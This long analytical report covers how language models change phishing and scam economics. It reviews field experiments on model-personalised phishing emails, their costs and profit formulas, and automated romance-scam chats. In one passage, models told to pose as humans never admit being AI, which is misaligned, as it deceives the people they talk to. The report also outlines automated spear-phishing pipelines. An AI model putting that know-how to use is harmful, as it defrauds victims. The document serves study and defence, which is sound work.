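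In August 2025, Microsoft found a phishing campaign that had probably used a language model to write code. According to Sublime Security, the campaign targeted organisations in the United States and hid malicious code in SVG files, an image format that can also contain programs. Microsoft's analysts attributed the code to a language model because it had long, overly descriptive names and an unnecessarily elaborate structure. The code was meant to get past security software, which a more fluent email would not have done.

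There is less evidence that criminals use models to write a different email for each victim. Baker and Cartier say that automatic personalisation with AI is already fairly common but not very good. They cite some phishing emails that arrive with a placeholder where the victim's details should be, such as an unfilled label for the victim's domain name. They saw no decline in these errors in 2025.

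A leftover placeholder is a typical mail-merge mistake. A model that wrote each email from facts about the recipient would have no placeholders to fill. The errors are therefore better evidence that many phishers still use templates than that AI personalises badly. They don't rule out successful personalisation by other criminals, because a well-personalised email wouldn't contain such errors.

Asaf Cidon, a co-author of the Barracuda study, expects the larger change to come from voice cloning. He told TechRepublic for its article *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that voice cloning had become very cheap and that he feared much more effective impersonation and BEC once attackers adopt it widely. The text-based estimates would not capture this change. A criminal could write a short email himself, then call the accounts department in the chief executive's cloned voice, and a detector would correctly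 label the email human-written.

AI companies also can't see what criminals do with models that run on the criminals' own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it, and use it without an account that a company could ban. Criminals careful enough to do this are missing from Anthropic's and OpenAI's data, and they may differ from the ones who got caught. Researchers can find traces of their work only in the emails and code they send out.

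## Whether machine-written messages deceive more people

Language models wrote about half of all spam by April 2025, but spammers may use them only to save time. Researchers can only learn whether generated messages deceive more people than human ones by sending both kinds and recording who falls for them. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) did this with 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. It was the first large field test of emails that a model had personalised for each recipient.

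### The Braunschweig experiment

Each employee received one email with a link, and the researchers recorded who clicked.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate (of delivered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by a model | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a human expert | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

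The paper's 10.0 percent rate for the model's personalised emails is a share of the emails sent, while the other three rates are shares of the emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the rate for the personalised emails is 10.4 percent.

The researchers started each personalised email with only the employee's email address. A program searched the web for the address and saved the first five results. Small language models summarised the facts about that person in a profile, chose a plausible sender from a prepared list and wrote the email. The emails were mostly on university themes, such as conference invitations and requests to collaborate, because the search mostly found academic pages. The researchers ran the models on their own hardware, as a criminal avoiding an AI company's checks would, and each email cost about three cents.

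The human expert was a senior researcher with experience in phishing. For each of the 100 recipients, the expert spent five minutes reading web pages about the person and two minutes writing. The expert used the same list of invented senders as the models.

The generic emails needed no research. The human-written one was a password-reset scam that the university had already used in its phishing training, adapted to the university's file-sharing service. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote three candidates for the other, and the researchers chose an invitation to a survey about communication at the university.

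### Better prose made no difference, and personalisation did

The generic emails had similarly low click rates whether the model or a human wrote them. The rate for the model's emails was 0.4 percentage points lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 points lower to 0.9 points higher. If fluent machine-written prose were much more persuasive in itself, a test with more than 3,600 delivered emails should have shown it.

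The comparison is limited because one email was a survey invitation and the other a password scam, so a more convincing story could have made up for weaker writing and produced the tie. The human template was also competently written, to train university staff. The experiment therefore can't show how a model compares with a criminal who writes bad German or English, which is where one would expect fluent text to help most.

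Personalisation clearly raised the click rate, but by less than the paper's headline claim ("almost triples"). Only employees with some public information could get a personalised email, and the search found such information for 4,010 of the 7,741. The other 3,731 all got generic emails, and they may have been less likely to click on anything, for example if some of their accounts were unused.

Czybik and colleagues had anticipated this and sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. According to their appendix, recipients clicked in 6.8 percent of the delivered emails written by the model (18 of 264) and 4.9 percent of those written by the human (14 of 283), or 5.9 percent for the two combined. The click rate for the personalised emails was about 1.8 times this combined rate, not 2.7 times.

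The gap between 10.4 and 5.9 percent is very unlikely to be due to chance, since a standard test shows that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in a thousand. The gap between the model's personalised emails and its generic one is less certain, because chance alone would produce it about one time in fifteen. Eighteen clicks are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

### The people with the most public information

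The researchers divided the people with public information into three groups of about equal size, by the length of the profile the model had written about each person. The phishing emails were less effective for people with longer profiles.

| Public information | Clicked on the model's personalised email | Clicked on a generic email (either author) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
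| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| High | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

For people with little public information, personalisation more than doubled the click rate. For people with a lot, it added almost nothing.

Czybik and colleagues think the click rate halved because of how the model handled the facts it was given. They suggest that it used the facts directly when it had only a few, but paraphrased when it had many and strayed from the details that would have made the email feel personal. The median share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 17 percent for the people with the longest profiles and 18 percent for everyone else. That difference fits their explanation but seems too small to account for a halved click rate.

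Differences between the recipients may be a better explanation. A university employee with pages of search results is probably a senior academic, and strangers regularly invite senior academics to dubious conferences. An email that flatters their research and asks them to join a conference looks like the junk they already delete, while a technician may never have received one. That would explain why the personalised emails did worse with this group and the generic ones did not. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it didn't test the same person with both a short profile and a long one.

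A criminal doesn't need to know much about a target. The emails worked best on people the search had found little about, perhaps only a role and a department.

### The warning, the filter and the expert

The university told all its staff about the exercise a week before the first email went out. It sent them training material and asked them to delete suspicious emails without clicking, even if they guessed that an email was part of the test. The staff council and the administration required this. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them, and conclude that their own rates are a lower bound.

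That is reasonable for the rates, but the ratio between personalised and generic emails could have gone up or down. The password scam closely resembled emails from the university's earlier training campaigns, which had click rates of 5.3 and 7.0 percent in 2024. Staff who had just reread the training material were best prepared for that email. Without the warning, the generic emails might have gained more clicks than the personalised ones.

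The university also put the sending server on its spam filter's list of trusted senders, so the experiment measured what happens after an email arrives. When the researchers ran their emails through the filter, it flagged one of 3,949. That is a strikingly low rate for the text of the emails, but a real campaign could also be blocked because of the reputation of its servers and domains. Czybik and colleagues point out that a filter could have caught their emails by the names of the invented senders after seeing a few.

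The human expert's 24.2 percent comes from 99 delivered emails, all written by one person. The 95 percent interval is about 17 to 33 percent, which is above the model's 10.4 percent, so the expert's lead is real. But a better model could beat a person who has seven minutes per email, so the expert may not be the upper bound that Czybik and colleagues assume. The models in the experiment were also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and in an informal trial the researchers found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles. By the end of 2026, 10.4 percent is probably a low estimate of what a well-equipped criminal could achieve against the same staff.

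### A small study with much higher click rates

News stories most often cite a figure of 54 percent from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. The researchers sent emails to 101 volunteers at universities. Some received a control email adapted from real spam, some received an email written by human experts, and the rest received emails that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written from web research about the recipients, with or without human corrections.

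The published percentages imply the group sizes in the table below. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small groups. For a click rate *p* among *n* people, with *z* = 1.96, the 95 percent interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the emails the model wrote alone, *p* is 14/26, or 0.538. The formula gives (0.538 + 0.074 ± 0.205) / 1.148, which is 0.53 ± 0.18.

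| Email | Recipients | Clicked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26 | 3 (12%) | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 (54%) | 35% to 72% |
| Model alone | 26 | 14 (54%) | 35% to 71% |
| Model with human corrections | 25 | 14 (56%) | 37% to 73% |

The model's emails clearly beat the control, but the claim that they performed "on par with human experts" is much weaker. By the same calculation, the model could be anywhere from 28 points worse than the experts to 27 points better. A study the size of this one would usually miss a gap like the 14 points by which the expert beat the model in Braunschweig, so the two experiments don't conflict.

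The experts' emails were also an odd benchmark, because Heiding and colleagues wrote one invitation to join a research project and sent it to everyone in that group, while the model wrote a new email for each person. The journal version adds that a formatting error changed the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and that 72 percent of the people who got those 11 clicked. That implies 8 clicks from the faulty emails and 5 (38 percent) from the 13 correct ones. Nobody knows why the error would have helped, and with so few emails the difference may be due to chance.

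Heiding and colleagues also see rapid progress, because models in the previous year's studies needed human help to match experts. One of those studies, an experiment by the same lead author with 112 participants, found click rates of up to 44 percent for emails by GPT-4 and up to 79 percent for the best human emails, according to Czybik and colleagues. The gap between human and model emails then closed mostly because the human click rate fell by 25 points, while the model's rose by 10. The emails and participants also differed, so the two studies are poor evidence for a trend in either direction.

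Half of these people clicked, compared with only a tenth of the staff in Braunschweig, who were expecting an attack. The main reason for the difference is probably how these participants were recruited. They had answered a flyer or an email, signed up for a $5 gift card, and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, and the researchers never mentioned phishing. So they were expecting messages from strangers about things that might interest them, and many were students who then got an offer of research work.

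The volunteers had also given their university and field of study when they signed up, which made it easy for the program to find the right person. The program produced an accurate and useful profile in 88 percent of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also a much stronger writer than the small models in Braunschweig. All of these factors raise the rate, but the study cannot show how much each contributed.

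Heiding and colleagues suggest that the true rate could be even higher, since only 60 of the 101 participants showed any sign of activity after signing up. But they counted a click as activity, and people who read the email, recognised it as phishing and ignored the gift card would look the same as people who never opened it.

The study recorded why recipients trusted or suspected the emails. Among those who answered a question about them, about 40 percent of the people sent the model's emails said the personal details had made them trust the message, compared with about 20 percent for the experts' email and none for the control. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender's address, which better writing does not change.

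### Emails that seem to come from inside

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compares phishing emails written by people and by language models. Lateral phishing comes from an account inside the victim's own organisation, usually one the criminal has hacked. For the study, the security team of a large American university sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees and let the emails bypass its filters.

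A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote three emails, one per situation, from the same instructions. The researchers then lightly edited the professional's emails so that each pair matched in sender, subject, urgency and personalisation. Both emails in a pair therefore used the same story, unlike the generic emails in Braunschweig.

| Story | Clicked: human / model | Entered data: human / model |
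|---|---|---|
| A supervisor asks for details about professional development | 21.7% / 21.3% | 10.6% / 11.1% |
| The university offers glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% / 10.3% | 2.5% / 4.2% |
| An unknown colleague offers remote work | 4.5% / 4.8% | 1.2% / 0.9% |
| All | 10.9% / 12.2% | 4.8% / 5.4% |

The model matched the professional on two stories and did clearly better on the eclipse story. Bethany and colleagues also mark the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 1.84 is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the overall result is best read as a tie.

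Even the eclipse result compares only two emails. Thousands of people received them, so the click rates are precise, but each author wrote only one email per story, and the professional's eclipse email may have been weaker than their usual work. Comparing models with human writers in general would require many emails by many authors. The same objection applies to the generic emails in Braunschweig.

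The story in the email affected click rates far more than whether a person or a language model wrote it. About 22 percent of people clicked when the request seemed to come from their supervisor, and about 5 percent when a stranger offered a job. In a questionnaire afterwards, 34 of the people who had entered data gave the internal address as their strongest reason for trusting the email. Some had discussed professional development with their supervisor that same day. A language model can't supply a hacked internal account, so criminals still have to obtain the most effective part of these emails in other ways.

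*The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, with 36,699 recipients in three organisations. It compared traditional phishing emails with emails written by language models and with QR-code phishing. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary, click rates exceeded 30 percent, particularly in smaller companies, and the generated emails had higher click rates than traditional ones in some cases. None of those emails was tailored to the individual.

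Generic emails got more than 30 percent of some recipients to click in one study and about 4 percent in Braunschweig, a more than sevenfold difference. Within the Braunschweig study, the expert's click rate was only a little over twice the model's. The organisation, the story and the warning can each change a click rate several-fold. A percentage from one study therefore can't be used to forecast the rate at another workplace, and only comparisons within a single experiment show the effect of the model.

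### How readers judge generated emails

The field experiments compared models with a phishing researcher, a communications professional and the people who wrote a training template, all of whom write better than most criminals. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) comes closer to comparing models with actual criminals, because it uses real phishing emails from the APWG's collection.

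Researchers had five models write emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, and picked 35 of the emails. They showed 70 American volunteers either generated emails or real phishing emails, mixed with ordinary office mail. On a suspicion scale from 1 to 5, readers gave the generated emails an average of 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. Those who saw the generated emails gave the office mail 3.11, so they found the phishing slightly less suspicious than the office mail.

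The gap is large, but several features of the study inflate it. People report phishing to the APWG because they have noticed it, so the collection underrepresents emails that fooled everyone. The researchers tried to keep only spear phishing, but by their own automated ratings, less than 9 percent of the emails they kept contained personal details, which suggests that most were generic. Nearly half the real emails also failed the rating for natural language, compared with almost none of the generated ones. The study therefore offers some evidence that phishing works better when its prose is more fluent than what criminals actually write.

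However, the study's readers were not the messages' intended recipients. A message to a supposed jazz fan in Brooklyn about a local festival looks plausible to a stranger, but the recipient would know at once if the model had wrongly guessed that they liked jazz. The readers had also been told to look for suspicious messages, which may be why ordinary office mail scored above 3 for suspicion.

For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 American workers, who each described their job, a colleague and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote phishing emails for each worker with four levels of personal detail, from the employer's name alone up to the colleague and the project. The workers, who knew the emails were fake, rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it.

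| Details in the email | Convincing (0 to 100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| + name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| + responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| + colleague and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the most detailed emails led to clearly more intended clicks than the least detailed ones. Adding a name and job title, which most people would think of as personalisation, had an uncertain effect.

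The workers' comments help to explain why. About two thirds of their remarks on personal details were in the email's favour and a third were against it, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One email mentioned lesson plans to a worker who doesn't do any. Others mentioned a department the employer doesn't have, or made a request that would normally have come through Microsoft Teams or a phone call.

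This may help explain the puzzling result from Braunschweig. Francia and colleagues gave the model correct facts, and more detail helped. The Braunschweig program had to collect its facts from the web and sometimes mixed up people with similar names. Longer profiles could have contained more mistakes, and an academic is unlikely to click on an invitation to speak about somebody else's research. Czybik and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of each group's profiles, so this explanation is a guess.

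The percentages themselves don't show how people would behave, because saying yes in a survey about fake emails has no consequences. Nearly a third of the workers said they would open the link in an email whose only personal detail was their employer, while about 4 percent of the Braunschweig staff actually opened the link in a generic email.

### What a click rate leaves out

A phishing email has to get past filters before it can deceive anyone. In the 90 days around Bethany and colleagues' experiment, the university blocked 752,087 phishing emails and removed another 40,944 after delivery. Its filters stopped about 95 percent of the phishing it eventually identified, and an experiment that bypasses them only measures what happens to the rest. If generated text mainly helps by getting more emails delivered, click rates will miss that benefit. Heiding and colleagues had to soften the text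 of their control email, which they had copied from real spam, because email programs kept blocking it. This hints that wording affects delivery.

A click is only an early step in a phishing attack. At Bethany and colleagues' university, 1,052 people clicked and 463 of them, or 44 percent, went on to enter data. The proportion was nearly identical for human and machine-written emails, so in this case clicks were a fair way to compare the two. They were a poor way to compare the emails' stories, because half the people who clicked on the supervisor's request entered data, but fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer did. The supervisor's email led about 4.6 times as many people to click as the job offer did, and ten times as many to enter data.

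Czybik and colleagues measured only clicks, so nobody knows whether people who followed a personalised link were as ready to enter a password as those who followed other links. They may have been, since someone who believes a conference is real may readily register for it. But they may have been less ready, because a conference invitation doesn't prepare its reader to enter a password the way a password-reset email does.

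Recipients who don't open the link also matter, because a single report can lead a security team to delete every copy of an email. In Francia and colleagues' survey, workers who would not have opened the link were less likely to report more personal emails and more likely to delete them. Across all responses, reporting fell from about 25 percent for the least personal emails to 16 percent for the most personal. If people behave this way at work, personalised phishing would last longer in each organisation and appear less often in collections like the APWG's.

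Finally, a stolen password or card number doesn't always lead to a loss of money, and no ethics board would allow an experiment that took people's money to measure how often it does. Heiding and colleagues could find no credible estimate of how many clicks end in a payment, so they borrowed figures from online marketing.

The gap is widest for business email compromise. Martin's email to Dana has no link, so it would have counted as a failure in every one of these field experiments, even if she had sent the $18,400.

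## How generated text changes the costs and profits of deception

A click is worth nothing to a criminal until somebody pays. Whether a fraud is worth running depends on what each message costs, how much work each reply causes and how much of the stolen money the criminal keeps. The average profit per recipient is:

*q*(*sV* − *h*) − *c*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *c* | Cost of researching, writing and sending one message |
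| *q* | Response rate, the share of recipients who click or reply |
| *h* | Cost of handling one response, mostly time spent in conversation |
| *s* | Share of responders who end up paying |
| *V* | Money the criminal keeps from each victim who pays |

Suppose a gang sends 10,000 emails at one cent each and 1 percent of recipients respond. Each response costs $5 to handle, and one responder in 50 pays $1,000. The average response brings in $20, or $15 after handling, so the 100 responses earn $1,500. After subtracting $100 for the emails, the gang's profit is $1,400, or 14 cents per recipient.

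A language model can reduce *c* and *h*, and personal details can raise *q*. A model could raise or lower *s*, because a more convincing first email also attracts people who back out later. It has little effect on *V*, which depends on getting the money past banks.

### What a personalised email has to earn

The Braunschweig experiment provides values for *c* and *q*. About 4 percent of recipients clicked on the generic emails, 10 percent on the emails a model had personalised and 24 percent on the expert's. A generic email costs almost nothing to write, and the model's emails cost about three cents each. The expert spent seven minutes on each email, which comes to $1.75 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour.

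Personalising an email pays if the extra clicks are worth more than the extra cost. For the model, a click must be worth at least $0.03 / 0.06, or 50 cents, where a click is worth *sV* − *h*.

| Choice | Extra cost per email | Extra clicks per 100 emails | A click must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's personalised email instead of a generic one | $0.03 | 6 | $0.50 |
| Expert's email instead of a generic one | $1.75 | 20 | about $9 |
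| Expert's email instead of the model's | $1.72 | 14 | about $12 |

The three-cent figure is uncertain because Czybik and colleagues give two conflicting totals. Their cost section lists $20 for web searches and about $100 for 50.5 hours on a rented graphics processor, or about $120 for 4,010 emails, which is about 3 cents each. Their introduction gives a budget of $150 for the 3,310 people who were sent the model's personalised emails, or 4.5 cents each. The itemised figure is easier to trust, but the difference hardly matters because the higher figure only raises the break-even value of a click from 50 to 75 cents. Both figures leave out the programmers' time, the extra training of the model that wrote the emails, and the domains and mail server.

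The 6-point figure is also a little high. Among employees with public information, the generic emails had a click rate of 5.9 percent, so personalisation by the model added about 4.5 points for comparable people. That puts the break-even value at 67 cents for the model and just under $10 for the expert.

The assumed wage matters more. At $2 an hour, seven minutes of work costs 23 cents, and writing by hand is more profitable than using the model once a click is worth about $1.50. However, a gang is unlikely to find many people as good as the expert at that wage. The model is also faster. One person would need about 58 eight-hour days to write 4,010 emails at the expert's pace, while the program took just over two days on a single processor.

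The value of a click varies greatly between frauds. Users of the Darcula kit collected about one card for every 15 clicks. If those clicks are typical, personalising messages with a model is profitable once a stolen card brings in $7.50, and personalising them by hand is profitable once it brings in about $130. In business email compromise (BEC), if only one reply in a thousand leads to a payment like Dana's $18,400, each reply is worth $18.40 before handling costs, enough to pay for seven minutes of an expert's time.

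By this reasoning, writing BEC emails by hand was already profitable before language models existed, and personalising messages is still unprofitable when a click is worth ten cents. The models matter most for frauds between these extremes, where a click is worth more than 50 cents but less than about $12. They can also help a BEC gang with few capable writers reach more people.

### Earlier estimates of the profits

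Hazell (2023) was among the first to measure *c*, the cost of machine-written spear phishing. According to Czybik and colleagues, Hazell used Wikipedia data to generate emails to more than 600 members of the British Parliament for a few cents each, but did not send them. The study therefore contains no evidence about *q*, how often such emails succeed.

Heiding and colleagues, who ran the 101-person experiment, also estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when it targets large audiences. The estimate relies on marketing figures they borrowed for the share of clicks that end in a payment.

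Such multiples are also very sensitive to the value of a click. With the Braunschweig figures, if a click is worth $7.30, the expert's emails make less than two cents per recipient after costs and the model's make 73 cents, more than 40 times as much. If a click is worth $50, the expert's emails make about $10.35 per recipient and the model's make about $5.17, half as much.

### Why absurd scam emails can be rational

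Emails offering a share of a dead official's millions in Nigeria seem comical to most people. Herley (2012) argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that this helps the scammers. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, cited a website that collects scam emails, where 51 percent named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34 percent named another West African country. Scammers who make up the rest of the story could easily name a different country.

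His explanation depends on *h*. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence and sometimes phone calls. The scammer loses most on people who write back for a while, then realise it is a scam or refuse at the last step. A plausible email would attract many of them, but an absurd one puts off nearly everybody except the most gullible, who are also the most likely to pay.

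Herley expressed this as a condition. Attacking everybody is profitable only if *d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*), where *d* is the share of people who would pay if attacked, *G* is the net gain from one of them and *C* is the cost of an attack. If 1 percent of people would pay, for example, the gain must be more than 99 times the cost. In a scam that begins with a bulk email, the costly "attack" is the conversation with someone who has replied, so *C* is *h*, *G* is *V* − *h* and *d* is *s*. The condition becomes *sV* > *h*, the same as in the profit formula.

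The invented numbers below show what happens when *h* falls. A scammer can send a million people either a plausible email or an absurd one, and each victim pays $2,000.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| Victims who pay | 10 | 6 |
| Income | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $25 to handle | −$5,000 | $9,500 |
| Profit if each reply costs $1 to handle | $19,000 | $11,900 |

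When people handle the replies, the absurd email earns more, even though it finds fewer victims. Once handling a reply costs less than about $9, the plausible email earns more. If a language model lowers that cost to $1, the scammer would earn more by dropping the Nigeria story and writing something believable. Four more people then lose money, and 900 more spend time in the conversation without losing any.

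One of Herley's examples shows the same effect. A scammer can tell likely victims from unlikely ones fairly well but not perfectly, 1 percent of people would pay, and a success is worth nine times the cost of an attack. The most profitable strategy is then to attack 34 percent of the people who would pay and 1.3 percent of those who wouldn't. If an attack costs a tenth as much, the same calculation gives about 80 percent and 17 percent. The scammer would have 2.4 times as many victims and would attack about 13 times as many people who wouldn't pay.

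Lower conversation costs would also make scams less risky to start. Herley calculated that a scammer who succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has a 37 percent chance of finding no victim in the first thousand. At $20 an attempt, the scammer would have lost $20,000 by then and might give up, while at 20 cents an attempt the loss would be $200.

Scam-baiters deliberately waste scammers' time with long replies. Herley recommended creating more of these false leads, since they hurt scammers most when real victims are rare. That defence is much weaker if a program answers the scam-baiter for a few cents.

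His evidence is the wording of the emails. He had no data on how many people reply to plausible and absurd versions, or how many of them pay. Scammers may tell absurd stories simply because they copy letters that have circulated for years. If his explanation is right, absurd stories should become rarer as scammers automate their replies. That trend would be only weak evidence, because email filters also learn to recognise famous scams, which gives scammers another reason to change the story.

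### Attacks that cost too much to try

Millions of people have weak passwords and answer security questions with facts that a stranger could find out, yet most of them come to no harm in a given year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argue that this is because a criminal who attacks people in bulk needs to profit on average, so a few spectacular successes aren't enough. A dog's name may occasionally get a criminal into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

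Language models could lower the cost of the research in this example. If a person paid $15 an hour takes seven minutes to find a dog's name, a million names cost $1.75 million. If a program could find each one for three cents, they would cost $30,000. Suppose the name opens one account in 100,000. The ten accounts would have to bring in $175,000 each to cover the human research, but only $3,000 each to cover the program. The criminal would still lose money if the accounts held less than that or the withdrawals failed.

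Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) had earlier divided attacks into two kinds. The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on the number of people attacked, while a targeted attack takes effort for each person. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they have to be able to identify and pick those who are worth more than average. Spear phishing by a model still has a cost for every target, but the cost is so small that the attacker can be much less selective. A technician with modest savings may well be worth attacking for three cents, even if the attack was never worth seven minutes of a skilled criminal's time.

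### Automated scam conversations

The best evidence on *h* comes from romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer spends weeks building an emotional bond by text and then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level workers, mainly trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to run scams in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

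The researchers mapped the staff of one operation in Myanmar with about 300 people. They found that 87 percent worked on making contact and building trust, mostly by typing from scripts. The other 13 percent took the victims' money, laundered it and managed the operation. The 87 percent is often cited as the share of the work a model could take over, but it is a share of one operation's headcount. Those workers' share of costs could be quite different, since senior specialists presumably earn far more than people held against their will.

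The gangs already filter people as Herley's theory predicts. A Malaysian survivor described collecting each target's name, age, job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. Workers dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts. If conversation became nearly free, gangs would have much less reason to drop them.

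Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish drafts, translate, and write replies based on the chat so far. OpenAI's reports describe the same uses. Fewer than 35 percent of the insiders described attempts at further automation, such as one worker using a model to answer many victims at once. None reported a gang that had automated the whole trust-building stage.

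The insiders gave cost as the main reason, saying that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through its developer's API. That is believable even though a phishing email costs only cents, because a long conversation needs thousands of replies and the model has to reread part of the history each time. Suppose a gang spends $20 a day to house, feed and guard a worker who handles 30 conversations, or 67 cents per conversation. A model that writes 100 replies a day in each conversation would cost $1 per conversation at one cent a reply, or 20 cents at a fifth of a cent. The insiders made their comparison in 2025 or earlier, and falling prices have probably weakened it since.

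### A week with a human and a machine

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust as well as a person. They told volunteers from a university community that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was actually a program that mainly used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept summaries of earlier days, and added delays and typing mistakes to seem human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

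Of the 22 people who finished, 10 (46 percent) installed the app for the program and 4 (18 percent) for the human. Volunteers also reported more trust in the program on a combined scale (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. Some suspected at times that they were talking to a machine, but nearly all who voiced doubts decided their partner was human. After the researchers revealed that one partner was a program, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it.

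The difference in app installations is less certain than it looks. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so the statistical significance of the difference depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the program's, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time. If only three did, the figure is 7 percent, and with less overlap it is higher still. The two partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle game and the program a productivity tool, so some people may just have wanted the productivity tool more.

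The human partners were university employees who had six hours of training and did this as part of their regular duties. Scam workers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better than these employees. The trial suggests that a 2025 model could keep up a friendly conversation for a week with people who had agreed to talk, at least as well as lightly trained amateurs. Because the volunteers had been asked to chat, it doesn't show how many strangers would reply to a first message, and it also doesn't show how many people would hand over their savings.

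The companies that supply the models do little to raise the cost of these conversations. Gressel and colleagues instructed three leading models to pose as humans, then asked each whether it was an AI. None said yes in any trial. They also ran 250 invented romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged some but always for the wrong reason, such as treating an affectionate joke as harassment. Friendly small talk contains nothing for such a filter to flag, and a filter that checks one message at a time can't detect a scam that develops over weeks.

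In all 145 accounts, the gangs handed victims over to senior staff for the last stage, when the victim invests. Insiders considered this stage too important to leave to a machine. A gang that automates only the early conversation still avoids most of the cost of people who never pay, because most of them drop out before the handover.

### Getting the money out

The strongest argument that language models matter less than they seem to is that writing was never in short supply. A gang can have cheap emails, patient conversations and plenty of victims, and still earn little if it can't collect the money.

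Florêncio and Herley's *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) explains why a stolen bank password is hard to turn into money. US banks must refund unauthorised transfers that customers report promptly, and they can reverse transfers between US accounts. A thief therefore needs a payment that nobody can reverse or trace, but banks usually want the customer to come in or confirm by phone before they send one. To get around this, the thief sends, say, $100 from the victim's account to a money mule, who keeps $10 and forwards $90 abroad in a way that the bank can't undo. When the victim complains, the bank takes the $100 back from the mule, so the thief has in effect stolen the $90 from the mule and the victim loses nothing.

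Each mule is therefore useful only until a victim notices, so the thief constantly needs new ones. Florêncio and Herley concluded that the number of mules and the amount each can forward determine the size of the business. As evidence, they noted that stolen credentials sold for 5 percent or less of the money in the accounts. They also compared PayPal, which was the target of 40 percent of phishing sites in 2007 on $12 billion of transactions, with the four largest US investment firms, which held over $4 trillion but together received less than 1 percent of attacks. Phishers apparently preferred accounts that were easy to empty over accounts with a lot of money in them.

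The same two researchers had proposed another possible explanation for the price evidence a year earlier. Sellers of stolen data often cheat their buyers, and buyers who expect to be cheated pay less. The comparison with the investment firms is harder to explain in another way.

If the supply of mules limits how much a gang can steal, better phishing adds little. Suppose a gang has 40 mule accounts a month and can move $10,000 through each before the bank closes it, or $400,000 in total. If its emails already give it access to $600,000, doubling the number of victims raises that to $1.2 million, but the gang can still move only $400,000. Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small fall in the number of stolen accounts "will not reduce fraud at all". By the same logic, a small rise would not increase it. In the profit formula, *V* for the extra victims would be close to zero, so even a three-cent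 email would cost more than it earned.

Delivery can also limit profits, though the Braunschweig emails didn't have to get past a spam filter. If only one email in 20 reaches an inbox, the break-even value of a click for the model's emails rises from 50 cents to $10.

The FBI's figures show that criminals still have trouble collecting the money they try to steal. IC3 has a team that contacts banks to stop fraudulent transfers, through what the FBI calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents in which criminals tried to steal $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million of that, or 58 percent. If a gang loses that share of its transfers, a click that would otherwise be worth $1 is worth 42 cents, which is less than the model's email needs to break even.

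Those 3,900 incidents are a small and unusual sample, about 0.4 percent of IC3's complaints. An average of nearly $300,000 was at stake in each, and the victims complained quickly enough for the banks to act. The $679 million equals about 3 percent of the year's reported losses, so most criminals in the FBI's data presumably kept far more than 42 percent of what they stole.

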